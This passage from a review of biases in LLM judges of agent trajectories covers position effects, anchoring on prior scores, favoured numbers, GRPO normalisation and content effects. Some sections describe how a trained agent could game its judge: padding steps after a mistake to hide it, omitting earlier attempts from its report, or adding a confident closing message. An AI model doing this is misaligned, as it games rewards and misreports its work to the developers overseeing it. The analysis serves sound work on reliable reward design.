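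Developers disagree about how much each part of an interaction should count, even when there are no consequences to consider. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, reports one score that gives more weight to early turns, because they strongly shape how people perceive a conversation. *SKG-Eval* (2026), another method for scoring dialogue, gives each turn about 10% more weight than the one before, so in a conversation of 20 turns, the last turn counts 6.7 times as much as the first. A developer who scores an agent's steps also has to choose whether to weight them equally or give some more weight than others.

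### Moving one fault through a record

No published experiment seems to have moved the same fault through an agent's trajectory to see where a judge misses it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserts one fault at a chosen step of a correct run, so its design would allow this test. Two other experiments varied the position of errors in shorter texts.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) started with 100 harmless spoken dialogues of three to ten turns. They replaced one turn at a time with an unsafe one and asked models to rate the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1. They measured sensitivity as the average drop in the rating at the severity level the judge detects least well, then compared sensitivity to unsafe content in the first and last turns.

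For Llama 3.1 8B, which read transcripts, sensitivity differed between the two positions by 0.31 on average, which is large relative to the model's overall sensitivity of 0.457. For Qwen2-Audio, the difference was only 0.03 when it read transcripts but 0.29 when it also heard the audio. If images have a similar effect, a judge of web agents might depend more on position when it sees screenshots as well as the list of actions. These are averages of absolute differences, so they don't show whether the judges were more sensitive to the beginning or the end. GPT-4o wrote a new unsafe turn for each position, so the faults were similar but not identical.

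The second experiment did find lower scores for late errors than for early ones. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) added wrong steps before or after a correct chain of medical reasoning. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the average quality score was 0.540 when the errors came first and 0.477 when they came last. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judge may give more weight to recent information, or that errors at the end may undermine the conclusion, in which case the lower score would be reasonable. The original chains had only two to five steps, so the experiment is also weak evidence about errors in the middle of a long run.

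### Labelling steps and tracing errors

Longer trajectories test whether a judge can follow the agent at all. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected over 67,000 human labels for agents' work on 305 computer tasks. They divided each task into subgoals, such as opening a presentation and adding a slide. The labelled trajectories average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. The judge received each trajectory in a single request, with a screenshot for every step, and answered four questions about each step.

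The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the best judge, with a second human who labelled the steps independently. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to performance on "yes" and "no" labels, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common answer:

| Question about the step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is this subgoal possible in the current environment? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
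| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was good at recognizing finished subgoals but much worse at recognizing progress. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 52.8 on progress, not far above guessing. A developer who wants step rewards would therefore do better to reward completed subgoals than to ask whether each step helped. But this would not penalize some wasted steps. In one run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions and still completed every subgoal.

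GPT-5.6 Sol also called a subgoal impossible in only 5.1% of cases, while human labelers did so in 15.3%. Such a judge might blame an agent for giving up on a subgoal it could never have completed. These averages cover all steps, so they can't show whether the judge was worse in the middle of a run.

Judging at this level is also expensive. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.82 per trajectory, so the 43,200 judgments in a typical training run by Yang and colleagues would cost about $35,000 instead of $545.

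Finding the step that caused a failure is harder still. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In each run, people marked the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. Half of these errors came at least 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly room price for the price of two nights. It later checked its budget and corrected a different mistake, but left the wrong room price in the plan.

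DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the right step in only 7.6% of runs when it read the whole record at once. The best existing method reached 13.2%. A new method reached 24.1% by first searching for suspicious steps, then checking whether an earlier instruction already contained the error. The existing methods scored 30% to 36% on another dataset with an average of 22 steps, but Zhang and colleagues note that the tasks differ too, so length may not be the only reason for the higher scores.

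People also find this difficult. Pairs of annotators in *LongRCA Bench* chose exactly the same step only 40% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures to their origins and compared these with another dataset's human labels. The origins were within one step of the labels in 66% of short runs and 45% of long ones. Some runs also contained a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure.

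A missing step is especially hard to place. If the shopping agent never opens page two, the error could be assigned to the moment it left page one, the purchase or the final report. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step as the mistake was right 96% of the time, because the labels put most omissions where the agent gave up. A judge could score well on such data without understanding the run. When omissions are labeled late, a researcher comparing early and late mistakes in natural failures could also confuse the effect of position with the difference between wrong actions and missing ones.

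### The order and length of whole trajectories

When a judge compares two trajectories, position can also mean which one it reads first. Bias from reading order is separate from bias about where a mistake occurs, since a judge might notice mistakes equally well throughout a trajectory and still favour whichever trajectory it reads first.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a test for this and other errors. The test damages a correct trajectory in one of nine ways, for example by changing a value, inventing a tool call, removing a step or padding the run with repeated steps. The judge then compares the damaged and correct versions in both orders. The test measures how often the judge makes the same choice in both orders, how often it prefers a padded run and how often it misses faults such as an invented tool call. The paper reports no results for agent trajectories.

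The published results come from a similar test on written answers, with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B as the only judge:

| Language | Same choice in both orders | Prefers the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 48% | 17.5% |

A judge can change its choice when the answers are swapped without consistently favouring one position. In Swahili, the correct answer won 8 percentage points less often when it came first. Ignoring ties, this means that the judge chose whichever answer came first in both orders for about 22% of pairs, and whichever came second for about 30%. Over many pairs, these choices mostly cancel out, leaving a small bias and a lot of random error. The test used only ten original answers per language, and each figure for padding is based on 40 judgments.

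Order bias is relatively easy to keep out of training because the developer decides which trajectory comes first and can average over both orders. A preference for length is a bigger problem because the agent controls how many steps it takes. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, found a 17.3% preference for longer responses in model judges and a 12.9% preference in people. Longer responses may sometimes be better, but not when the extra length is just repeated text.

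Under the Bradley-Terry formula, padding directly raises the reward only when the judge prefers the padded version in more than half of comparisons. If the judge prefers it in 25%, as in Hindi, its reward is about 1.1 lower than the unpadded version's. Padding can also raise the reward indirectly, by moving a mistake to where the judge is less likely to detect it.

### Which faults would survive training?

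Suppose a judge detects a fault with probability 0.8 at the start of a trajectory, 0.4 in the middle and 0.9 at the end. It detects each fault independently and never raises a false alarm. Each fault does 0.5 points of harm, and the judge deducts 0.5 points for each one it detects.

The expected penalties are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 at the start, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 in the middle and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the end. The effect on the agent follows from the earlier formula for training with a penalty weight β. If the agent initially makes each fault half the time and β is 0.1, its fault rates after training are:

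| Position of the fault | Expected penalty | Fault rate if avoiding it is free | Fault rate if avoiding it costs 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 1.8% | 27% |
| Middle | 0.20 | 12% | 73% |
| End | 0.45 | 1.1% | 18% |
| Anywhere, with a perfect judge | 0.50 | 0.7% | 12% |

If avoiding a fault takes no effort, training makes all three faults less common, but the middle one remains far more common than the others. The last column covers faults that take effort to avoid, such as when checking the phone model uses up steps that the agent needs later. Avoiding a fault is still worthwhile, because it takes 0.3 in effort and prevents 0.5 in harm. But the expected penalty in the middle is only 0.2, so training raises the rate of that fault from 50% to 73%.

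With a success detector, the middle fault also tends to be the last one that training removes. Suppose the detector accepts a run only if it notices no fault. A run with faults at the start, middle and end then has a 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.012 chance of being accepted. Fixing only the end raises this to 0.12, fixing only the start to 0.06, and fixing only the middle to 0.02. Once the agent has fixed the start and the end, the detector accepts 60% of its runs, and fixing the middle raises this to 100%. The agent then has a strong reason to fix the middle, unless doing so takes too much effort or training has already stopped.

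An agent might also learn to add harmless steps after a mistake so that the mistake is no longer at the end. For a mistake at checkout, adding enough steps lowers the expected penalty from 0.45 to 0.20, which raises the score as long as the extra steps are themselves penalized by less than 0.25 points.

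## What do anchors and uneven scale use do to numeric rewards?

Suppose a judge gives the shopping agent 2 out of 5 for buying the $6.99 phone case. The agent then cancels the order and buys the one for $4.99. If the judge can see the earlier 2 when it scores the second purchase, it may give a lower score than that purchase deserves. Psychologists call this pull toward an earlier number anchoring. Judges also use some numbers far more often than others, even when they have seen no earlier score. Both biases can change a numeric reward without any change in the quality of the agent's work.

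Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel was irrelevant to the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have just seen and don't move far enough from it. Later studies found the effect in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, even among experts.

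### Earlier scores in the judge's prompt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier scores affect judges in a similar way. Eight models scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering.

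The team used three versions of the prompt: one with no history, one that said the text was a revision, and one that also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a randomly drawn prior score below 4. For each combination of model, text and prompt, they made 100 calls at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

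The texts never changed and the prior scores were random, so an unbiased judge would give the same average score with every prompt. These are the differences between the prompt with a prior score and the one with no history:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
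| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's figure is the least precise, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied so much between texts. The small rises in acceptance for the last two models could be due to chance.

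Code review scores dropped by only 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. An anchor may also have little effect when a judge checks whether an order went through. But the experiment tested only texts, so it can't show how large the effect would be when a judge scores agent trajectories.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the number itself. When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing, the average was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the piece was presented as a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the score's digit was 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. In the wheel of fortune experiment, by contrast, a higher number led to a higher estimate. GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign of weak work. On one summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each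 extra point of prior score, which looks more like classic anchoring. The attempt number appeared only together with the prior score, so the design can't separate their effects.

It can be reasonable for a judge to give weight to an earlier score. Nobody told these models that the scores were random, and a real score for the same text would contain information. But a score for a previous attempt may be out of date, because the agent could have fixed the problem since then.

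Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. With the ordinary prompt, the history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points. When they asked for a step-by-step analysis of the rubric, the drop grew to 0.63. When they warned the model to disregard prior scores and attempt numbers, the size of the prior score stopped mattering, but the history still lowered the score by 0.46. The warning also raised the average score to 4.50 without the history and 4.04 with it, so the summary now passed on average in both cases.

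The warning worked better in an experiment with labels instead of scores. GPT-4.1 sorted 441 commercial messages into three classes, sometimes after seeing a wrong label from an earlier judgment. It corrected 21.6% of the messages that an older classifier had got wrong, but only 11.3% when it saw the old label. On messages that the classifier had got right, seeing a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy on those messages was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. These results cover one model and one kind of message, so a developer can't rely on the warning elsewhere without testing it.

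### Where agents meet their old scores

A judge is exposed in the same way when an agent retries after a rejection and the judge's next prompt includes the earlier verdict. Scoring individual steps can also expose it. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), the OPPO AI Agent Team had a model score an agent's possible next steps from 0 to 10, using a prompt with a field for the "Previously assigned score (for reference only)". The prompt for comparing whole trajectories has a similar field. The team used these judgments to guide a search during the task, not to train the agent, and didn't measure whether the old scores affected the new ones.

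If a developer used such scores as rewards, a good early step could count more than once. Suppose a quarter of each step's score comes from the score before it, close to the 0.27 that GPT-4.1 showed on the summary. An extra 3 points on the first step would then add 0.75 to the second score, 0.19 to the third and so on, for a total of 4 points over a long trajectory. The same improvement on the last step would add only 3, so the agent would gain more by improving its first step.

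A penalty tied to the attempt number would be a harmless offset if every attempt in a GRPO group had the same number, but many agents decide for themselves whether to try again. Suppose the judge takes 0.4 points off every revision. If the agent's first purchase deserves 3.8 and a second would deserve 4.1, the revision scores only 3.7, so training favours keeping the first purchase. An agent that writes its own report could also learn to leave out its earlier attempts. A developer may well want to penalise retries because they take time, but should then choose the penalty deliberately.

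Anchors can also arise within a single answer. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries on four qualities together. Its scores for coherence and for consistency with the article correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. This gap may be partly because the experts rated nearly all summaries as highly consistent, which leaves little variation to correlate. But GPT-3.5's coherence ratings also agreed less with the experts' when it rated other qualities first. If a judge of the shopping agent rates "found the cheapest case" first and "completed the checkout" second, a low first rating could lower the second, penalizing the agent twice for one mistake.

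Scores for successive moments can rise even without an anchor. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) found that models rating a robot's progress frame by frame often gave steadily rising scores, regardless of how well the robot was doing. The paper attributes this to the strong similarity between neighbouring frames and reports that shuffling the frames largely solved the problem. An agent trained on the scores from unshuffled frames would earn rewards as time passed, even if it made no progress.

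### Favourite numbers

Judges scoring on a scale from 1 to 100 may use only a few of the numbers, so their scores can be less precise than the scale allows. When Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 ratings on such a scale from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most fell between 70 and 100. The models chose 90 and 95 especially often and almost never used the range from 1 to 60. GPT-4's ratings agreed best with human experts' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

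Newer judges also use some numbers disproportionately often. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on 13 different scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum score 78.9% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 most often, 58.5% of the time, although 7.0 is equivalent to only 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. No developer would choose such a scale, but the result shows that the judge tends to pick a familiar number instead of the one at the corresponding position on the scale.

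Telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer made its scores differ less between scales, especially in mathematics. Without this instruction, 65% of scores for mathematics answers on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on the 0-to-5 scale, compared with 3% with it. For open-ended chat questions, the share fell from 97% to 72%. Even on the more usual scales, scores depended more on the choice of scale for tasks that called for judgment than for tasks with checkable answers.

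Kim and colleagues also compared judges' scores on the 0-to-5 scale with their scores on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Scores moved by more than 10 points in 5% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus and 13% for GPT-5.4, but in 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing a strong judge with a small one to save money may therefore change how the scale is used as well as reduce accuracy.

In an extreme case, a judge uses only two scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a ten-point scale with half points and gave each of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written assessments were coherent. A developer who chose graded rewards to credit partial progress would in effect get a yes-or-no verdict from such a judge.

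The scores a model gives can also depend on a number's place on the scale or in the prompt. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that scores for texts cluster at the midpoint and at whole numbers. On scales centred on zero, models tended to give texts that weren't toxic a 0 rather than the lowest score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that each score's position in the rubric's list of options influenced six judges. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) checks whether such differences are more than random variation by reversing which end of the scale is good, then comparing the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between repeated judgments on an unchanged scale.

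Unused ranges also affect how much risk the agent learns to take, because a judge that avoids low scores penalizes serious mistakes only slightly. Suppose a judge gives 95 for buying the right phone case, 70 for buying nothing and 60 for buying a wrong case that can't be returned. Trying to buy then raises the average score whenever the chance of success is above 10/35, or 29%. If the judge gave the wrong purchase 0 instead, the chance would have to be above 70/95, or 74%.

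### Scores that depend on what else is shown

A developer can save money by putting several attempts in one prompt, but the judge may then score each attempt differently than if it saw that attempt alone. *Judged in Company* (2026) cites work on screening decisions in which 1% to 27% of verdicts changed when models judged items in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. The direction of the change may depend on the judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), Mistral 7B rated an answer higher when the other answers shown were correct and lower when they were wrong, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse.

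*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) studied a similar effect in models that make choices themselves. Four models, including GPT-4, repeatedly chose between slot machines in fixed pairs and saw what both machines paid. They then chose between machines from different pairs. In one task, a machine that paid about $18 had always been paired with one that paid $15, and a machine that paid about $21 with one that paid $24. The $21 machine is the better choice of the two, but only the $18 machine had paid more than its partner.

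In this task, a model that maximized its winnings would choose the machine with the better record in its original pair in 62.5% of the new choices. The tested models did so 72% of the time, and 93% of the time when the prompt spelled out which machine had paid more in each round. Across all five tasks, these explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on the new pairs from 77% to 73%. A pretrained model without chat tuning showed a similar bias when the prompt included the comparisons, so chat tuning can't be the only cause.

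Hayes and colleagues described the choices with a mixture of two values:

v = (1 − ω) · (absolute value) + ω · (relative value)

The absolute value is the payout's position between the lowest and highest payouts seen so far, from 0 to 1. The relative value is 1 for the better payout of a pair and 0 for the worse. Average payouts in the task ran from $15 to $36, so $18 has an absolute value of about 0.14 and $21 about 0.29. With the ordinary prompt, the weight ω on the relative value averaged 0.13 across tasks and models, which gives both machines a value of about 0.25. With explicit comparisons, ω averaged 0.26, which gives the $18 machine a value of 0.37 and the $21 machine 0.21.

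If judges value attempts in the same way, the harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. GRPO removes a shift that a whole group shares, but filtering by score does not. If a developer keeps every attempt that scores at least 8, a mediocre purchase from a weak group may get into the training data while a better one from a strong group stays out.

### Eight attempts with nearly the same score

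Bunched scores are a particular problem in group-relative training, which compares each attempt's score with the group's mean. Suppose the shopping agent makes eight attempts and the judge gives each one 8 out of 10. Every score equals the mean, so the agent learns nothing from the group. That is the right result if the attempts were equally good, but if one was better and the judge defaulted to 8 anyway, the agent misses the chance to learn from it.

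Now suppose one attempt gets a 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation about 0.331, so the normalized scores, called advantages, are:

(9 − 8.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65 for the attempt with a 9

(8 − 8.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38 for each of the others

The result would be the same if one attempt had scored 10 and the others 1. *SeekJudge* (2026) uses this calculation to train computer-use agents on graded scores in groups of eight, so the example matches a real setup. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts, the higher score always becomes +1 and the lower −1, regardless of the size of the gap.

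The attempt gets the same +2.65 whether the extra point reflects better work, such as checking the second page of results, or only a confident closing message.

Yes-or-no rewards limit this magnification. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies differences by 2 to 3. Graded scores have no such limit. If one attempt scores 8.1 and the others score 8, the division multiplies the difference by about 30. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a system that recommends products, where a single vote out of 40 could earn the same advantage as a unanimous vote. One training run with such rewards became unstable, though another stayed stable after a change that controlled length.

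The problem may get worse as the agent improves. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents on open-ended tasks, argues that good attempts become so similar that the judge can't tell them apart. Their scores then differ mostly because of noise and irrelevant preferences, such as one for length, and normalization magnifies those differences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation and calls the result an "illusory advantage". Even if real differences in quality outweigh a bias early in training, the bias could therefore dominate later.

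Some developers try to spread the scores out. The judge prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reserves the top score for nearly complete matches and lists what the judge must verify before it gives a 4 or 5. That judge scores predictions of what a computer will show next, not agents' behaviour, but a developer could write a similar rule for trajectories. The rule would help only if the judge can detect the differences it describes.

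### Single scores or pairwise choices?

Asking the judge to compare attempts avoids the problem of favourite numbers, and some evidence suggests it works better for agents. Klissarov and colleagues found that comparisons gave more reliable rewards than numbers the model wrote directly. In an OPPO study, an agent attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks several times, and a model picked one result for each task. The success rate was 63.0% when the model compared the results and 59.4% when it scored them separately. The gap is only six tasks, but comparison also beat scoring by 2 to 5 percentage points in three kinds of step-by-step search.

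*ArenaRL* and *ArenaFlow* (2026) train agents by ranking their attempts in a tournament. *ArenaFlow* gives the best of N attempts a reward of 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced values in between. After normalization, the best of eight gets about +1.53 and the worst about −1.53. Every group therefore produces a training signal, even when all eight attempts are equally good. In that case, scoring each attempt separately might correctly have given no signal, but the ranking rewards whatever irrelevant feature decided the matches.

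A model forced to choose between two answers can pick a winner even when there is no real difference between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 points out of 10, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both models still picked winners when they compared answers directly, but their picks often changed when the comparison was repeated.

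Comparisons also seem easier to manipulate than separate scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added irrelevant features that judges like to the worse of two answers. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores. One likely reason is that a choice doesn't show how small a difference is. Suppose a judge would score a purchase 8.1 with a confident report and 8.0 with a plain one, but picks the confident one in 75% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit turns this into a reward difference of 1.1. If the judge picks a correct purchase over a wrong one in 95% of comparisons, the reward difference between those two is 2.9. The confident report then adds more than a third as much reward as getting the purchase right, though it added only a tenth of a point when the judge scored each purchase separately.

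Long trajectories make comparison harder still. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used recorded conversations of 25 minutes or more. Two of the four judges picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. The judge that was best at direct comparison did about as well when the team derived its preferences from scores it gave each conversation separately. On pairs with clearly different quality, its accuracy was 91.0% with comparison and 90.3% with scores, and on harder pairs it was 64.8% and 62.8%.

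Comparing every pair of attempts also takes more judgments than scoring each attempt separately, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attempts, as *SCAN* (2025) notes. Eight attempts need only eight separate scores, but they form 28 pairs, which take 56 judgments if the judge reads each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only seven matches, plus any used for seeding, but a good attempt that loses an early match through a judging error is eliminated.

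A developer can reduce the harm from forced choices by allowing ties, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) does for indistinguishable attempts. Two equally good phone case purchases could then get equal rewards if the judge uses the option. The judges that Andrade and colleagues tested rarely chose "uncertain" when they could, so a developer would need to check how often a judge declares a tie between two copies of the same trajectory.

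## Do a judge's prior beliefs distort its reading of a trajectory?

Before a judge reads a trajectory, it already has expectations about what a successful purchase looks like. These expectations can distort its reasoning. A content effect occurs when someone reasons better or worse depending on whether the conclusion fits what they already believe. Psychologists usually test for it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

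| Valid but unbelievable | Invalid but believable |
|---|---|
| All mammals walk. | All flowers need water. |
| Whales are mammals. | Roses need water. |
| Therefore whales walk. | Therefore roses are flowers. |

The first argument has a false premise, but if all mammals did walk, whales would have to walk too. In the second, every sentence is true, but the premises don't support the conclusion, because many things besides flowers need water. The same form of argument would show that mice are insects, since all insects need oxygen and so do mice. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

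### People and models on the same puzzles

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested people and five models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on three kinds of puzzle in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They wrote new puzzles so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers, and they varied the content within each logical form.

The easiest task was completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models did well, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were unbelievable. They tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed from the premises. Most of them were more sensitive to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable.

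The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 breaks it. Most people find this hard, but many more solve the same puzzle when the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21. People and models both did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant in two of the models.

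People and models differed most on this task. People did no better than chance overall, and the larger models generally did better than them. According to the 2022 preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, people often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, here D and 3. Models made this mistake less often but more often chose a card that the rule doesn't cover, such as F. Larger models were more accurate, but their content effects were not necessarily weaker.

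### Has the effect shrunk in newer models?

The best newer models show almost no content effect on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and compared accuracy when logic and belief agreed with accuracy when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, but reached 47 points for a small Llama model.

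However, this measure exaggerates the effect in some weaker models. The 160 syllogisms include versions with nonsense words, which count as unbelievable. As a result, 58 of the 78 syllogisms in the conflict group are valid, compared with only 18 of the 82 in the other group. A model that called every argument invalid would be right 26% of the time in the first group and 78% in the second, a gap of 52 points that has nothing to do with belief. The last column below estimates this part of the gap from each model's overall rates of accepting valid and invalid arguments:

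| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Measured gap (points) | Gap expected without any content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 28 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 32 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −14 | −25 |

The Qwen reasoning model's large gap therefore seems to come from rejecting too many arguments of every kind. Llama and Gemma still show a content effect of about 10 points, although Gemma's measured gap is in the opposite direction.

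Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably stop its prior beliefs from distorting its judgment. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often wrote out plausible-looking reasoning and still rejected a conclusion because it was false in reality (birds aren't cows, for example). *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it, and found significant confirmation bias, a tendency to favour what one already believes, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. Models trained to reason may do better, since Qwen3-32B's bias on one of the tasks was close to zero with extended reasoning turned on.

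The improvement may not extend to judgments without a formal answer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management scenarios that test six biases. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. On confirmation bias, all seven leaned the opposite way from people. But each bias had only five scenarios, and some models reasoned only briefly (GPT-5.1 used under 120 tokens on average).

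### From syllogisms to trajectories

None of these experiments asked a model to judge an agent, but judging requires the same kind of inference. To accept that the shopping agent bought the cheapest phone case, a judge has to establish four facts and draw a conclusion:

1. The list that the agent used contained every phone case in the shop.
2. The agent chose the lowest price on that list.
3. The agent ordered that case.
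4. The shop accepted the order.
5. Therefore the agent bought the cheapest phone case.

The table applies these steps to an ordinary-looking run and an odd one:

| Step | Ordinary-looking run | Odd run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete list | No: a next-day delivery filter hid the $4.99 case | Yes: the agent opened the shop's full price list as a spreadsheet |
| 2. Lowest price | Yes: $6.99 | Yes: $4.99 |
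| 3. Ordered | Yes: through the basket | Yes: through a form for item numbers |
| 4. Accepted | Yes: a thank-you page appeared | Yes: the payment page froze, but the order history shows a paid order |
| Correct verdict | Failure | Success |

A judge with a content effect could get both verdicts wrong. It might reason that successful purchases end with a thank-you page and this run ends with one, so the run succeeded. That argument has the same invalid form as the one about roses. In the odd run every step holds, but the judge might reject the conclusion because the run doesn't look like a successful purchase, just as people reject the argument about whales. Agreement bias could explain the first mistake but not the second. A judge could make both mistakes even after reading every screen correctly.

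A judge should use its expectations when the evidence is incomplete, but it shouldn't give them too much weight. Suppose 80% of ordinary-looking runs succeed (odds of 4 to 1), and a filter like this one is ten times as common in failures as in successes. Under Bayes' law, seeing the filter divides the odds by ten, so the chance of success falls to 29% and the judge should reject the run. A judge that gives the evidence half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale divides the odds by only √10, or about 3.2, so it puts the chance of success at 56% and accepts the run.

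The same error makes the judge underrate unusual runs. If only 20% of them succeed and a paid order is ten times as common in successes as in failures, an unusual run with a paid order has a 71% chance of having succeeded, but the biased judge puts it at 44%. An agent that tries both familiar and unfamiliar routes would probably learn from these verdicts to prefer the familiar ones, even when an unfamiliar one is more reliable.

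### Judges that can check the work

A judge with tools can look for missing evidence itself, but its expectations may affect where it looks. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a classic puzzle to test how models search for evidence. The model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and tries to find the rule they follow by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fits. If the model suspects "even numbers" but the real rule is "increasing numbers", it learns little from proposing 8, 10, 12. It would learn more from 1, 2, 3, which its guess rules out.

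Reasoning raised the share of puzzles Qwen3-32B solved from 33% to 41%, but it made the model's tests more one-sided. For every triple that contradicted its guess, the model proposed about two that fitted the guess when it didn't reason and seven when it did. A judge that searched this way might open the order confirmation and the basket but never remove the delivery filter.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) tested confirmation bias in judges that could inspect an agent's work by querying the database, opening files, running code or searching the web, depending on the task. The agents had worked on databases, files, web research, terminal tasks and software bugs. Each judge assessed about 980 trajectories three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process after telling each judge in its instructions that a domain expert had already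 reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Each benchmark's own checks supplied the correct answers.

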